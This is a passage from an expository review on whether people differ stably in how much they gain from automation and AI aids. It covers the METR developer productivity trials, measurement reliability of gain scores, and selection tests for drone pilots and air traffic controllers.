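Experts can lose time with an aid even if they catch all its mistakes, because catching them takes time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested 16 programmers for the research organisation METR. The programmers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average, listed 246 real tasks. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI, so every programmer worked both with and without it.

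The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote.

A simple model shows why this is more likely to happen to experts. Suppose a task takes *t* minutes by hand, and it takes *v* minutes to instruct the AI, wait and check the result. If the result is usable with probability *a*, and otherwise the person has to do the whole task by hand, AI saves time on average only when

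*v* < *a*·*t*

With a 40% chance of a usable result, an expert who could do the task in 30 minutes saves time on average only if checking the result (*v*) takes under 12 minutes. For someone new to the project who would need two hours, the limit is 48 minutes. The newcomer would probably take longer to check the result and miss more of its flaws, but could save much more time.

Becker and colleagues found some support for this. AI slowed programmers down more on the kinds of tasks they knew well. The programmers had rated their familiarity with each task before learning whether they could use AI, so regression to the mean is not a concern. But the researchers warn that they had too little data to draw firm conclusions about subsets of tasks.

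The programmers were also wrong about how AI had affected them. Beforehand, they expected it to cut their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. If a task took 100 minutes without AI, they would have thought it took 80 minutes with AI, when it actually took 119. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer than others, so they did not lack a sense of time in general.

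This misplaced confidence differs from the kind in Lee and Moray's work. To know whether AI saves time on a task, a programmer would have to do the same task with and without it, which nobody does in ordinary work. The programmers may also have valued something other than speed, since 69% kept using the AI code editor after the experiment, and some said the work took less effort with it.

Asking people how much they gain is therefore a poor way to find out who gains most. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. On average, they estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed they gained and what was measured.

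The 2025 experiment used models that are now out of date. METR began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had reduced task time by 18% for the returning programmers (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

Some of the new programmers worked on smaller and less mature projects. If AI helps least in large projects that people know well, the new programmers should have gained more than the returning ones. The estimates are in the opposite direction, but they are too uncertain to support either view.

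*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates how much time AI saved individual programmers. The average saving was 7%, and the largest for any one programmer was 25%. Programmers also seemed to have some idea of which tasks AI would help with. The saving was about 12% on tasks where they had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. But TFD picked the one-hour threshold partly because it made the difference larger, and gave no margins of error.

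The true range is probably wider. METR found that many programmers no longer wanted to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put some off. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. The missing people and tasks are likely to be the ones AI helps most, so the experiment provides the least information about the programmers who benefit most.

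## Are the differences stable?

An employer who knows which operators gain most from an aid this month will want to know whether the same operators will gain most next month, and from the next version of the aid. A difference between people is stable if they rank in roughly the same order when researchers measure them again, even if everyone's scores rise or fall.

Individual differences could be stable in four ways. A person's answers to a questionnaire might stay the same over weeks. Their behaviour with one system might stay the same from session to session, so that a controller who rarely checks a conflict alarm on Monday rarely checks it on Friday. That behaviour might also carry over to other systems, and the benefit the person gets from automation might last. One of these can stay the same while another changes. For example, the controller could give the same answers about trust twice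 but check the alarm half as often the second time.

Researchers usually measure stability with a retest correlation, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. If scores follow a bell curve and the retest correlation is 0.50, someone who scores in the top half the first time has a 67% chance of doing so again. If the correlation is 0.80, the chance is about 80%.

### Questionnaire scores

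Scores on Singh and colleagues' complacency scale were stable, with a retest correlation of 0.87 over three months. The sample was small, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.77. However, the scores were only weakly related to missed failures, so their stability does not necessarily make them useful.

Attitudes to a particular technology may change faster. In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 93 freelance workers to do tasks from their own occupations with AI agents. Among the 76 who answered the same questions before and after the tasks, trust in agents to work without oversight rose by 0.58 points on average. It rose by 1.03 points among the half with lower skill estimates and by 0.16 among the others.

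Some workers' trust rose much more than others', so an employer who relied on the first survey could be wrong about who trusts the agents most. The workers also came to believe that agents could do more by themselves, but how much independence they wanted agents to have did not change significantly. Preferences about automation may therefore be more stable than beliefs about what it can do.

### One system, several sessions

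In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searched for undersea threats over several sessions with an aid that pointed out possible targets. On average, they rejected about 20% of the aid's valid cues and accepted about 25% of its invalid ones. Both rates stayed fairly low across sessions, although trust in the aid fell.

A stable average can hide large changes in individuals. Suppose half of the people accept 40% of invalid cues and the other half accept 10%. If the two halves swapped rates in the next session, the average would still be 25%. To find out whether the same people keep making the same mistakes, researchers have to correlate people's rates in one session with their rates in the next.

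The air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues gives some idea of how consistent individuals are within a single day. Differences between students accounted for only about 37% of the variation in whether they resolved a missed conflict, and 15% of the variation in how long they took. This limits how well any trait could predict a person's response to a single failure.

A trait could predict more about a person's average response to many failures, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. If a share *ρ* of the variation in response to one failure is between people, the measurement reliability of a person's average over *n* failures is

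*n*·*ρ* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·*ρ*)

Each student met six failures in an hour and a half, which gives a measurement reliability of about 0.78 for resolving conflicts and 0.51 for speed. The experiment could therefore rank students fairly well by how many missed conflicts they resolved, but not by how fast they resolved them. Ranking them by speed with a reliability of 0.80 would take more than 20 failures, or over five hours at the same rate. If the automation missed only 1% of conflicts, that ranking would take over 100 hours.

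An employer might therefore be able to predict who will catch more failures over a career, but not who will catch the next one. Even the career prediction assumes that people who did well that day would do well on another. A student who had slept badly, for example, might have done poorly at all six failures. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports that measurement reliability improved with the number of trials among more than 250 people who took cognitive tests over several days, but concludes that finding trait-like stability may take more than one session.

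### Changes within a person

When the two groups in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment were combined, rises and falls in students' trust and workload around their own averages predicted recovery, but the averages themselves did not. The results imply that a student who normally resolves 70% of missed conflicts will resolve about 57% when their workload rating is one point above their own average, and about 76% when their trust rating is one point above its average.

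Fatigue mattered both within and between students. When a student was one point more tired than usual, they resolved about 62%. A student whose average fatigue was one point higher than other students' resolved about 67%. Each point of fatigue therefore made a smaller difference between students than within the same student.

Among students whose automation only highlighted converging aircraft, each extra point of average workload lowered the odds of resolving a missed conflict by a factor of 1.21. Among those whose automation resolved conflicts by itself, responses were about 3.4 seconds faster for each extra point of average engagement. But Griffiths and colleagues found no overall evidence that the effects of workload and engagement depended on the type of automation, so the contrast between the groups could be due to chance.

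The group's earlier experiment, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2022), is a further reason for caution. Its 102 students used the automation that resolved conflicts by itself, and only those whose average trust was at or above the sample mean responded more slowly after their trust rose. The more trusting students took almost ten seconds longer to respond for each point their trust rose. Students whose average fatigue was lower than others' responded faster when their fatigue rose, and workload had no effect.

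None of the trust and fatigue effects reappeared in the same condition of the later experiment, but workload now had an effect. The later students were more tired and reported more workload, possibly because they had already spent an hour judging pairs of aircraft. However, they resolved missed conflicts about as often and as fast as the earlier students, so Griffiths and colleagues doubt that the extra hour explains why the results differed.

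Two students might give the same trust rating for different reasons. One student's trust may have risen because they stopped looking for errors, which would slow their response to a failure. The other's may have risen because they learned which conflicts the automation tends to miss, which would help their response.

Given these results, a fixed trait can predict little about recovery. A questionnaire might identify people who tire easily, but it cannot predict whether they will be tired when the automation fails. In the combined results, fatigue was the only state whose average predicted recovery, and the effect was small.

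A trait could still affect how strongly people react to a change. One operator might recover equally well at a workload of 4 or 8, while another might miss twice as many conflicts at 8 as at 4. This would be a stable difference in workload tolerance, even if both operators had the same average workload. Griffiths and colleagues' model did not estimate a separate effect of workload for each student, and six failures per person would have been too few to do so accurately.

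### From one system to another

Most of the experiments on traits gave each person one kind of automation, so they cannot show whether someone who follows one aid too readily would do the same with another. The *CollabSkill* study comes closer, because it randomly paired workers with one of five AI agents before each session. Two AI graders scored the finished work from 0 to 100, and Shao and colleagues treated each score as

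*y* = *s_A* + *s_H* + noise

where *s_A* is the agent's skill and *s_H* is the worker's skill at collaborating with agents. A worker who does well with several agents gets a high *s_H*. The equation assumes that a worker's skill adds the same number of points whichever agent they use. It is a reasonable way to compare agents fairly, but it takes for granted that the skill carries over instead of testing it.

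Shao and colleagues also compared the workers' results with those of the agents working alone. Workers in the top quarter by estimated skill beat the agent 74% of the time, while those in the bottom quarter beat it 27% of the time. This suggests that people differ greatly in how well they work with AI.

But the skill estimates came from the same sessions as the wins, and each worker had only about four sessions. Suppose all the workers were equally skilled, their scores varied only by luck, and they won whenever they scored above the average. If we sorted them by their average score over four sessions, the top quarter would have won about 76% of the time and the bottom quarter about 24%. Luck alone would have produced a smaller gap in the real study, because the difficulty of the task and the agent's own result also affected who won, but it could still account for much of the gap. Shao and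 colleagues could check by estimating skill from some of each worker's sessions and counting wins in the rest, like the split sampling in the study of radiologists.

Some of the differences are probably real. Workers who said beforehand that they were more familiar with language models had higher skill estimates, and the rank correlation of 0.30 is unlikely to be due to chance. But people become more familiar with AI by using it, so the correlation is evidence for the value of experience rather than for a fixed trait.

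Even if people keep their habits, those habits may not keep predicting how well they do. Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Principal Trait Analysis*, had a language model read students' conversations with an AI tutor in a programming course and identify ways the students differed. A model then scored each conversation on the ten most distinguishing traits. Among students who took the course in autumn 2024, adding these scores to earlier assignment marks raised the explained share of variation in exam results from 34% to 48%. Among those who took it the following spring, the share rose from 20% to about 26%, which was not statistically significant. Ten meaningless scores would have added roughly four percentage points in a sample of that size.

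The same method worked slightly better than chance for professional programmers. Traits found in their sessions with coding agents explained an extra 3.4% of the variation in success among programmers whose data had not been used to fit the model. Ikram and colleagues warn that these traits may not be skills, partly because the traits did not reliably generalise between settings and showed no clear trend over time, whereas a skill would be expected to improve with practice.

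### Why a gain is harder to measure than a score

Subtracting a person's unaided score from their aided score combines the measurement errors of both but removes what the scores share, including much of the real difference between people.

Suppose that aided and unaided scores vary equally, and that their errors are unrelated. Let *R₁* and *R₂* be the measurement reliabilities of the two scores and *C* the correlation between them. If each score has a variance of 1, the variance of the difference is 2 − 2*C*. The real part of each score has a variance of *R₁* or *R₂*, and unrelated errors do not contribute to *C*, so the real part of the difference has a variance of *R₁* + *R₂* − 2*C*. The measurement reliability of the gain is therefore

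(*R₁* + *R₂* − 2*C*) / (2 − 2*C*)

The table shows the result when both scores have a measurement reliability of 0.80, which is quite good for a short test.

| Correlation between aided and unaided scores | Measurement reliability of the gain |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 0.80 | 0 |

In the last row, the scores with and without the aid correlate as strongly as they can, given their measurement error, so everyone gains the same amount and any measured differences in benefit are noise. At a correlation of 0.60, half of the variation in measured gains is noise. Doubling the number of trials both with and without the aid would raise the reliability of the measured gains from 0.50 to 0.67, and reaching 0.80 would require four times the original number.

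Unreliable measures of benefit make it harder to find traits that predict it. If a trait truly correlates with benefit at 0.30 and researchers measure both with a reliability of 0.80, they need about 135 people for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship. If the reliability for benefit is only 0.50, they need about 215. Many of the experiments on personality and working memory had fewer participants.

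A gain can also be easy to measure because the aid makes people perform more alike, as good aids often do. Suppose aided scores vary only half as much as unaided ones, and the correlation between them is 0.60. The measurement reliability of the gain rises to about 0.62, but the gain now correlates at −0.87 with the unaided score. It would mostly measure how badly people did without the aid, which the employer would already know from the unaided test.

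How researchers assign cases also affects the noise in each radiologist's estimated benefit. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, 107 of the 140 radiologists read 30 cases with AI and a different 30 without it. A radiologist who happened to get harder cases with AI would seem to benefit less. The other 33 read the same 60 cases with and without AI, which avoids this problem, though they might have remembered some cases from the first reading.

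### Strong average effects, weak rankings

A task that shows a large effect of automation in every experiment is often poor for comparing people, as Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain in *The reliability paradox*. Experimenters call an effect reliable if it nearly always replicates, which is easiest when everyone responds in much the same way. But a researcher can rank people only if they respond differently.

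One example is the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink. They are slower when the word "red" appears in blue ink than when the word and ink match. Several laboratories repeated the experiment, and all found this effect. But when researchers test the same people twice, the size of each person's slowdown is often not very consistent.

*Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) explains that the chance of detecting an average effect depends on the total variation in people's scores, so real differences between people make the effect harder to detect, just as measurement error does. How well a test ranks people depends instead on how large the real differences are compared with the error. The table applies this to two invented aids that each raise accuracy by five points on average.

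| | Similar gains | Varied gains |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of real gains | 1 point | 6 points |
| Standard deviation of measurement error | 3 points | 3 points |
| People needed to detect the average gain | about 6 | about 16 |
| Measurement reliability of individual gains | 0.10 | 0.80 |

An aid that helps everyone by about the same amount produces a dependable average effect, but researchers can learn almost nothing from it about who benefits most. Researchers have favoured laboratory tests of attention with strong average effects. If they have chosen automation tasks in the same way, they may have picked tasks that are bad at distinguishing people. An experiment can therefore show convincingly that an aid helps on average while giving only a very noisy estimate of how much it helped any one person.

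How well a test ranks people also depends on who takes it. Krajcsi points out that university students are more alike than the general population, so the same test with the same amount of error will rank them less well. Most of the laboratory experiments on automation used students. The differences might be easier to measure in a mixed workforce, but they could be even harder to measure among pilots, whom airlines have selected and trained to perform alike.

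*Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that low measurement reliability also makes differences between groups look smaller. A comparison of people with high and low complacency potential could therefore miss a real difference in how much they benefit from automation.

Better tasks can make measures of individual differences more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports five experiments with versions of the Stroop task and similar tests that pushed people to process the conflicting information. Two of the redesigned tests measured individual differences reliably in under 100 trials each. Researchers could try something similar with automation, for example by including more cases in which the aid is wrong in ways that only some people notice. This would make the measure more precise, but the aid less like one that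 people use at work.

### Is working with AI a separate ability?

One way to look for stable differences in benefit is to test whether working well with AI is a separate ability. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, studied 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points, and a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised it by 23. The people who did best alone also did best with AI, but those who did worse alone gained most.

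Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of each problem together. Separate abilities for working alone and working with AI explained the answers better than a single ability, by about five standard errors. Knowing how well someone solves problems alone is therefore not enough to predict how well they will solve them with AI, though the two abilities may still be related.

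The best evidence on consistency compares how much people gained from AI on problems it could solve alone and on problems it could not. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, which Riedl co-wrote, reports that people improved on both kinds. Those who gained most on one kind tended to gain most on the other, with a correlation of 0.80 (95% interval: 0.53 to 0.96). Copying the AI's answers would not explain the gains on problems it could not solve. The correlation is much stronger than most of those for personality or trust, but it comes from different problems within one study, not different occasions or jobs.

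The ability seems to involve theory of mind, which here means working out what the AI does and doesn't know and adapting to it. People with better theory of mind did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. However, Riedl and Weidmann found that the quality of the AI's responses also varied with moment-to-moment changes in how well a person took the AI's perspective. As in the air traffic experiment, some of the apparent difference between people may come from variation within each person over time.

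*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study of a board game, suggests that success with AI can also have little to do with lasting skill. Players with an AI assistant finished with an average of 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 for players without one. When the assisted players later played alone, they did not reliably do better than the others, although they rated their own success higher. Those who had scored higher with AI tended to score lower alone (a correlation of −0.31 among 97 players).

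One possible reason is that some players let the AI choose their moves, which raised their scores but taught them little. If so, their advantage would last only as long as the AI played better than they did. Copying the AI is less likely to explain Riedl and Weidmann's results, because it would not have helped people improve on problems the AI could not solve.

A person's benefit also depends on their tasks. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* notes that in the study of customer support agents, the same agent gained more from the assistant on relatively rare problems. An experienced agent who gains nothing from it in their usual work might therefore gain a lot after moving to an unfamiliar product.

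To test directly whether benefit is stable, researchers would have to measure each person four times, with and without one system and later with and without another. They would also have to allow for measurement noise in the gains. If each gain had a reliability of 0.50, the retest correlation would be only about 0.50 even if no one's real benefit had changed.

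## Can operators be selected for automated work?

Gains from automation are hard to measure, but an employer who has already decided to automate a job may only need to predict how well people will perform with the automation. The employer could then hire those who score best on tests that predict this performance, much as air forces and air traffic control agencies already choose trainees.

### The Air Force meta-analysis

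The US Air Force suspected that its entry tests did not measure everything that highly automated jobs require. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020) therefore pooled correlations between people's characteristics and their performance.

For the analysis of performance with automation, Brady and colleagues included only studies in which people worked with an automated system or got help from one. This excluded studies in which people steered a drone by remote control without such help. Many researchers had not reported the correlations, because individual differences were not their main interest, so Brady and colleagues derived some from other statistics and got others directly from the researchers. They then averaged the correlations across studies, giving larger samples more weight.

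They also pooled studies of monitoring and multitasking, because they expected automation to leave operators with more of both.

| Characteristic | Performance with automation | Monitoring | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Fluid intelligence | No studies | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Attention control (self-reported) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
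| Neuroticism | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.16 |

Spatial ability was the best predictor of performance with automation, with a correlation of 0.52. It has predicted performance well in tasks that involve scanning a display for targets or editing a route, but it may matter less for automation without a visual element.

The personality results are much less certain, because few studies have examined personality and performance with automation. The 95% confidence interval for conscientiousness ran from 0.08 to 0.42. Agreeableness correlated with performance at 0.15, and openness had no significant relationship with it. The average correlation for extraversion was near zero, but its interval ran from −0.44 to 0.36, so extraverted people might do considerably better or worse than others. Brady and colleagues warn that many researchers used very short questionnaires, which probably made personality look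 less important than it is.

Conscientious people did better at monitoring but slightly worse at multitasking, and the correlation with multitasking was negative in every study. Brady and colleagues suggest that attention to detail hinders people when they have too much to do, which would fit the conscientious students in Lin's drone experiment. The correlation of −0.07 accounts for only half a percent of the variation in multitasking performance, so conscientiousness would do little harm in a job full of multitasking, but an employer could not count on it to help either.

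The table's columns come from different studies with different tasks, so comparing them is not evidence of a trait-by-automation interaction, in which working memory would matter more with automation than without it.

Boredom proneness had a correlation of +0.31 with performance, which would mean that easily bored people do better with automation. But Brady and colleagues explain the result by the difficulty of staying attentive during long periods of monitoring, and they cite research linking boredom proneness to lapses of attention. This explanation makes sense only if easily bored people do worse. Perhaps a high score meant low boredom proneness in the analysis, or a minus sign was left out. An employer should find out which before using such a questionnaire, because reading the correlation the wrong way would lead them to hire the wrong people.

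Brady and colleagues found too few comparable studies to estimate how personal characteristics relate to complacency, workload or situation awareness. Employers therefore can't use their meta-analysis to predict who will monitor automation too little. Brady and colleagues also found no studies of general mental ability and performance with automation. This gap matters because general mental ability is one of the best predictors of performance across jobs, and many employers already test it in some form.

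### What a correlation is worth

The correlation between a test and later performance is called the test's validity, *V*. If test scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the people an employer hires will on average perform better than the applicants as a whole by

*i*·*V*

standard deviations, where *i* is how far the average test score of the people hired is above the average of all applicants, also in standard deviations. If the employer hires the top 20%, *i* is about 1.4. The table shows the improvement over hiring at random.

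| Test and its validity | Hiring the top 50% | Hiring the top 20% | Hiring the top 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (0.15) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Conscientiousness (0.26) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Working memory (0.43) | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Spatial ability (0.52) | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.03 |

An employer who hires the 20% of applicants with the highest working memory scores can expect about 74% of those hired to perform above the applicants' average. If the employer selects on agreeableness instead, the figure is about 58%, not much better than the 50% expected from hiring at random.

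These numbers are right only if the correlations from research also hold for job applicants. That is doubtful for the questionnaires, because applicants can fake their answers.

### Good operators or people who benefit?

A test that predicts performance with automation need not predict who gains from it. Suppose a test has a validity of *V_A* for performance with the automation and *V_U* for performance without it, and that performance has a standard deviation of *S_A* with the automation and *S_U* without it. Each extra standard deviation on the test then changes the benefit by

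*V_A*·*S_A* − *V_U*·*S_U*

If a working memory test has a validity of 0.43 both with and without the automation, and performance has a standard deviation of 10 points in both conditions, the top 20% of scorers will average 6 points above the mean in each. They are therefore better operators, but they benefit from the automation only as much as the average operator does.

Now suppose the automation makes people perform more alike, so that the standard deviation falls to 6 points. The same high scorers will be only 3.6 points above average with the automation, so they gain 2.4 points less than the average applicant. The employer should still hire them, because they will do the automated job best. But an employer who tested a new aid on these people would underestimate how much it helps others.

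An employer with both automated and manual posts has to decide who goes where. Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow studied the equivalent problem in education, where different teaching methods may suit different students, which they called an aptitude-treatment interaction. A test of general ability might predict good marks under both methods without showing which method suits a particular student better. For the same reason, the employer needs evidence of a trait-by-automation interaction, in which the relationship between a trait and performance differs between automated and manual work.

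Even a real interaction may have little practical value. Suppose each extra standard deviation on a test lowers the benefit from automation by 2 points, and the average benefit is 5 points. Only people more than 2.5 standard deviations above average, less than 1% of the total, would do better without the automation, so the employer might as well give it to everyone. If the average benefit were only 1 point, about 31% of people would do better without the automation. Using the test to decide who gets it would then raise average performance by about 0.4 points over giving it to everyone.

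Tests of who benefits are most useful when automation is scarce, for example while an agency is still installing it. If there is only enough for half of the staff, giving the automation to the half who score lower on the test, instead of choosing people at random, would raise the average benefit among those who get it by about 1.6 points, whether the overall average is 1 point or 5.

Theory of mind is one candidate for such a test. Riedl and Weidmann linked it to success with AI but not to success when working alone. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, people with a theory-of-mind score of zero would get no benefit from AI. The estimate is −0.07, but the 95% interval runs from −0.84 to +0.70, so they might gain or lose. An employer would also need a measure of theory of mind that works before hiring and predicts benefit in the job.

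Unaided skill may be a simpler guide. In their meta-analysis of human-AI experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether AI helped people was which of the two did better alone. People improved greatly when the AI was better, but not when the people were. The finding comes from comparing experiments, so it does not prove that the same is true of individuals within one workplace. But it fits the formula from the discussion of trust, in which a person gains from following an aid only if the aid is more accurate than they are.

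Unaided skill also helps predict who copes best when automation fails. In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, participants first judged whether pairs of aircraft were in conflict, then supervised automation that did some or all of this work for them. Those who had judged the pairs better stepped in faster and more accurately when the automation failed, though much of the variation remained unexplained. An employer might therefore choose people to supervise automation by testing how well they do the work without it.

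### What a new test adds

Most large employers already test applicants, so a new test is worth only what it adds. If two tests have validities of *V₁* and *V₂* and correlate with each other at *c*, the best combination of them has a validity of

√[(*V₁*² + *V₂*² − 2·*V₁*·*V₂*·*c*) / (1 − *c*²)]

Suppose an employer already uses a test of general mental ability with a validity of 0.40, and considers adding a working memory test with a validity of 0.43. Working memory and general mental ability are closely related, so suppose the two tests correlate at 0.70. The combined validity is then about 0.45. If the employer hires the top 20%, adding the working memory test raises the average performance of the people hired by only about 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 if it were the only test used.

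### Drone pilots

The US Air Force has the best published data on selecting drone pilots. It scores applicants from 1 to 99 by combining a written pilot aptitude test, computer tests of coordination and spatial orientation, and previous flying hours. The Air Force introduced the score in 1993 for pilots of crewed aircraft and now also uses it for drone pilots. Trent and Aguilar (2020), in *Validation of the Pilot Candidate Selection Method (PCSM)*, tested how well the score predicted training results for both groups.

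| Training result | Ordinary aircraft, first phase (756 trainees) | Drones, initial screening (449 trainees) | Drones, instrument training (370 trainees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying grades | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Academic grades | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Overall merit score | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The score predicts results in drone training about as well as in ordinary pilot training. The Air Force can use it to identify good trainees for either job, but it is little help in deciding which job a particular person should do. These findings cover flying grades and exams, not how well people supervise an automated drone years later.

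Brady and colleagues recommended studying whether multitasking tests could help select operators. Trent and Aguilar had data on one such test, in which applicants memorise items, do arithmetic, watch a display and listen for sounds all at once. They describe an earlier study in which a two-minute version predicted trainees' flying performance (correlations of 0.19 to 0.21). The same tasks done one at a time did not predict it, so the combined test seems to measure something that the separate tasks miss.

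But adding the multitasking test to the existing score barely improved its predictions. The correlation with flying grades rose from 0.31 to 0.32 in the initial drone screening, and from 0.22 to 0.23 in instrument training. Part of the reason may be that Trent and Aguilar chose the weights to predict who would complete ordinary pilot training. The multitasking test by itself correlated at 0.19 with flying grades in drone instrument training, and at 0.25 with the existing score among applicants. By the formula above, weights chosen for drone pilots could have raised the correlation from 0.22 to about 0.26, which would still be a small improvement.

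In *Predictive validity of pilot selection instruments for remotely piloted aircraft training outcome*, Carretta (2013) examined an earlier group of 139 trainees from a course for officers with no flying experience. The combined score correlated at 0.48 with passing the course, and 74.8% of the trainees passed. There was no minimum score at the time, but Carretta calculated that a minimum of 25 would have screened out 12 of the trainees who failed and raised the pass rate to 80.2%.

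By these figures, the minimum would also have rejected about 11 trainees who went on to pass, almost as many as the 12 failures it would have prevented. About 104 of the 139 trainees passed and 35 failed. With 12 fewer failures, a pass rate of 80.2% means that only about 93 would have passed. Rejecting the other 11 could be worthwhile if training is expensive and there are plenty of other applicants, but not if the Air Force is short of pilots.

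### Air traffic controllers

The German Aerospace Center tests applicants for the country's air traffic control company, DFS. The applicants take 11 cognitive tests, then two work samples. In one, they guide aircraft through a simplified airspace while also solving auditory tasks, and a tester gives them feedback as a coach would. Those who pass go on to team exercises, an English exam and an interview with two controllers and two psychologists.

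Seemüller, Hasse and colleagues (2024), in *Validating ATCO Selection and Training*, followed 603 successful applicants through air traffic controller training, which about 70% completed. Cognitive tests predicted how well trainees did in initial training, which consists of theory and simulations. The tests did not systematically predict performance in later training with real traffic, or who would qualify as a controller. The work samples and the interview predicted all three outcomes.

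This suggests that a test should resemble the job, although the interviewers may have predicted so well partly because they also knew the results of all the earlier stages. An employer selecting people to supervise automation might therefore need work samples in which automation occasionally fails. The German work samples mostly test whether people can handle traffic themselves.

Restricted range makes this kind of study hard to interpret, because test scores predict performance less well among people who all scored high. The psychologists recommended only 6% of applicants in a comparison group of 13,133, and those they rejected never started training. If an employer hired only the top 20% on a test with a validity of 0.43, the correlation between scores and performance among those hired would be about 0.22. If it hired only the top 6%, the correlation would be about 0.18.

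Restricted range may not fully explain why the German cognitive tests failed to predict later results. A correlation of 0.18 would be easy to detect in a group of 603, and the same scores did predict initial training, which 92% of the trainees passed. But the applicants had to pass several different hurdles, which can weaken a correlation further. For instance, someone with a mediocre memory may have been selected only because they did exceptionally well on the work samples.

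Researchers can correct for restricted range if they know how much more scores vary among applicants than among the people hired. If this ratio is *k* and the correlation among the people hired is *V*, the estimated correlation among all applicants is

*k*·*V* / √(1 − *V*² + *k*²·*V*²)

Broach, Byrne and colleagues (2013), in *The Validity of the Air Traffic Selection and Training (AT-SAT) Test Battery*, used a correction of this kind for 1,950 American controllers. Scores on the entry test correlated at 0.127 with whether the controllers became fully certified at their first facility. The correction raised this to 0.188, implying that *k* was about 1.5. Even the corrected figure is low for a test that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to choose its controllers.

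Two earlier studies of working controllers compared their AT-SAT scores with their job performance and found the test valid. Researchers had used the same approach with FEAST, a European entry test. However, working controllers may not try very hard because they have no job at stake, according to answers published by IFATCA (2026), an international federation of controllers' associations. Those who run FEAST now mainly compare applicants' scores with their later training results. This is a fairer test, but a long time passes between the two measurements. Broach and colleagues suggest that the time and the training itself probably weakened the correlation they found.

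American controllers still start with an aptitude test unless they have previous experience, but AVweb's *Inspector General to Audit FAA Air Traffic Controller Training* reports a failure rate of over 30% at the FAA's academy in fiscal year 2024. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), an audit for the US Senate, found that hiring and training a controller takes two to six years, and that the FAA does not consistently use the data it collects to assess how well these processes work. Better use of existing data might therefore improve selection more cheaply than a new test.

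### When the automation changes

Validating a selection test can take many years. The German applicants took their tests between 2008 and 2013, some finished training only in 2018, and the report appeared in 2024. Seemüller and colleagues acknowledge that a study with such complete training data cannot describe current selection and training. An employer who took as long to validate a test for a particular aid would probably have replaced the aid before the results were ready.

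An update to the aid can change who gains most from it, even if the operators stay the same, so a prediction of who benefits may not hold after the update. Selection for general abilities is less vulnerable to this problem, because those abilities help with many kinds of work.

Brady and colleagues expect future systems to make fewer but more complex errors. If so, operators will have to stay alert for longer between errors and understand more when one occurs. They therefore argue that researchers need to know why a trait predicts performance, not just that it does. If neurotic people do worse because multitasking makes them anxious, for example, neuroticism should matter less once automation takes over some of the tasks.

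### Fairness and genetic tests

A test that predicts performance can still exclude some groups more than others. Among about 14,000 people who took the Air Force tests, men averaged 45 on the combined pilot score and women averaged 28. Under US guidelines, a test may have an adverse impact if a minority group qualifies at less than 80% of the majority's rate. Trent and Aguilar calculated that if the pilot score were the only requirement, women would qualify at 80% of men's rate and racial minorities at 72% of the majority's rate.

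An employer can defend such a test by showing that it is valid and relevant to the job, and that they have looked for alternatives. Trent and Aguilar considered the multitasking test partly because men and women differed less on it, but including it in the combined score did not narrow the gap between the sexes.

This defence would not work for a genetic test. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 prohibits most US employers from using genetic information to decide whom to hire, even if it predicts performance. The Act's employment rules do not cover uniformed members of the armed forces, so the Act might not stop the Air Force from choosing drone pilots by their genes.

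There are good ethical reasons not to select operators by genotype. Applicants cannot change their genes by practising, and a genetic test reveals information about relatives who have not applied. An employer who selected for a gene variant could also end up selecting by ancestry. The evidence is far too weak to justify these harms, since the finding that DBH genotype predicts how well people resist an aid's bad advice comes from a single study of 100 people.

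## Training operators and fitting automation to them

Most employers have to work with the operators they already have. They can train them or adjust the automation to them, and either might reduce differences between operators that a selection test would only detect.

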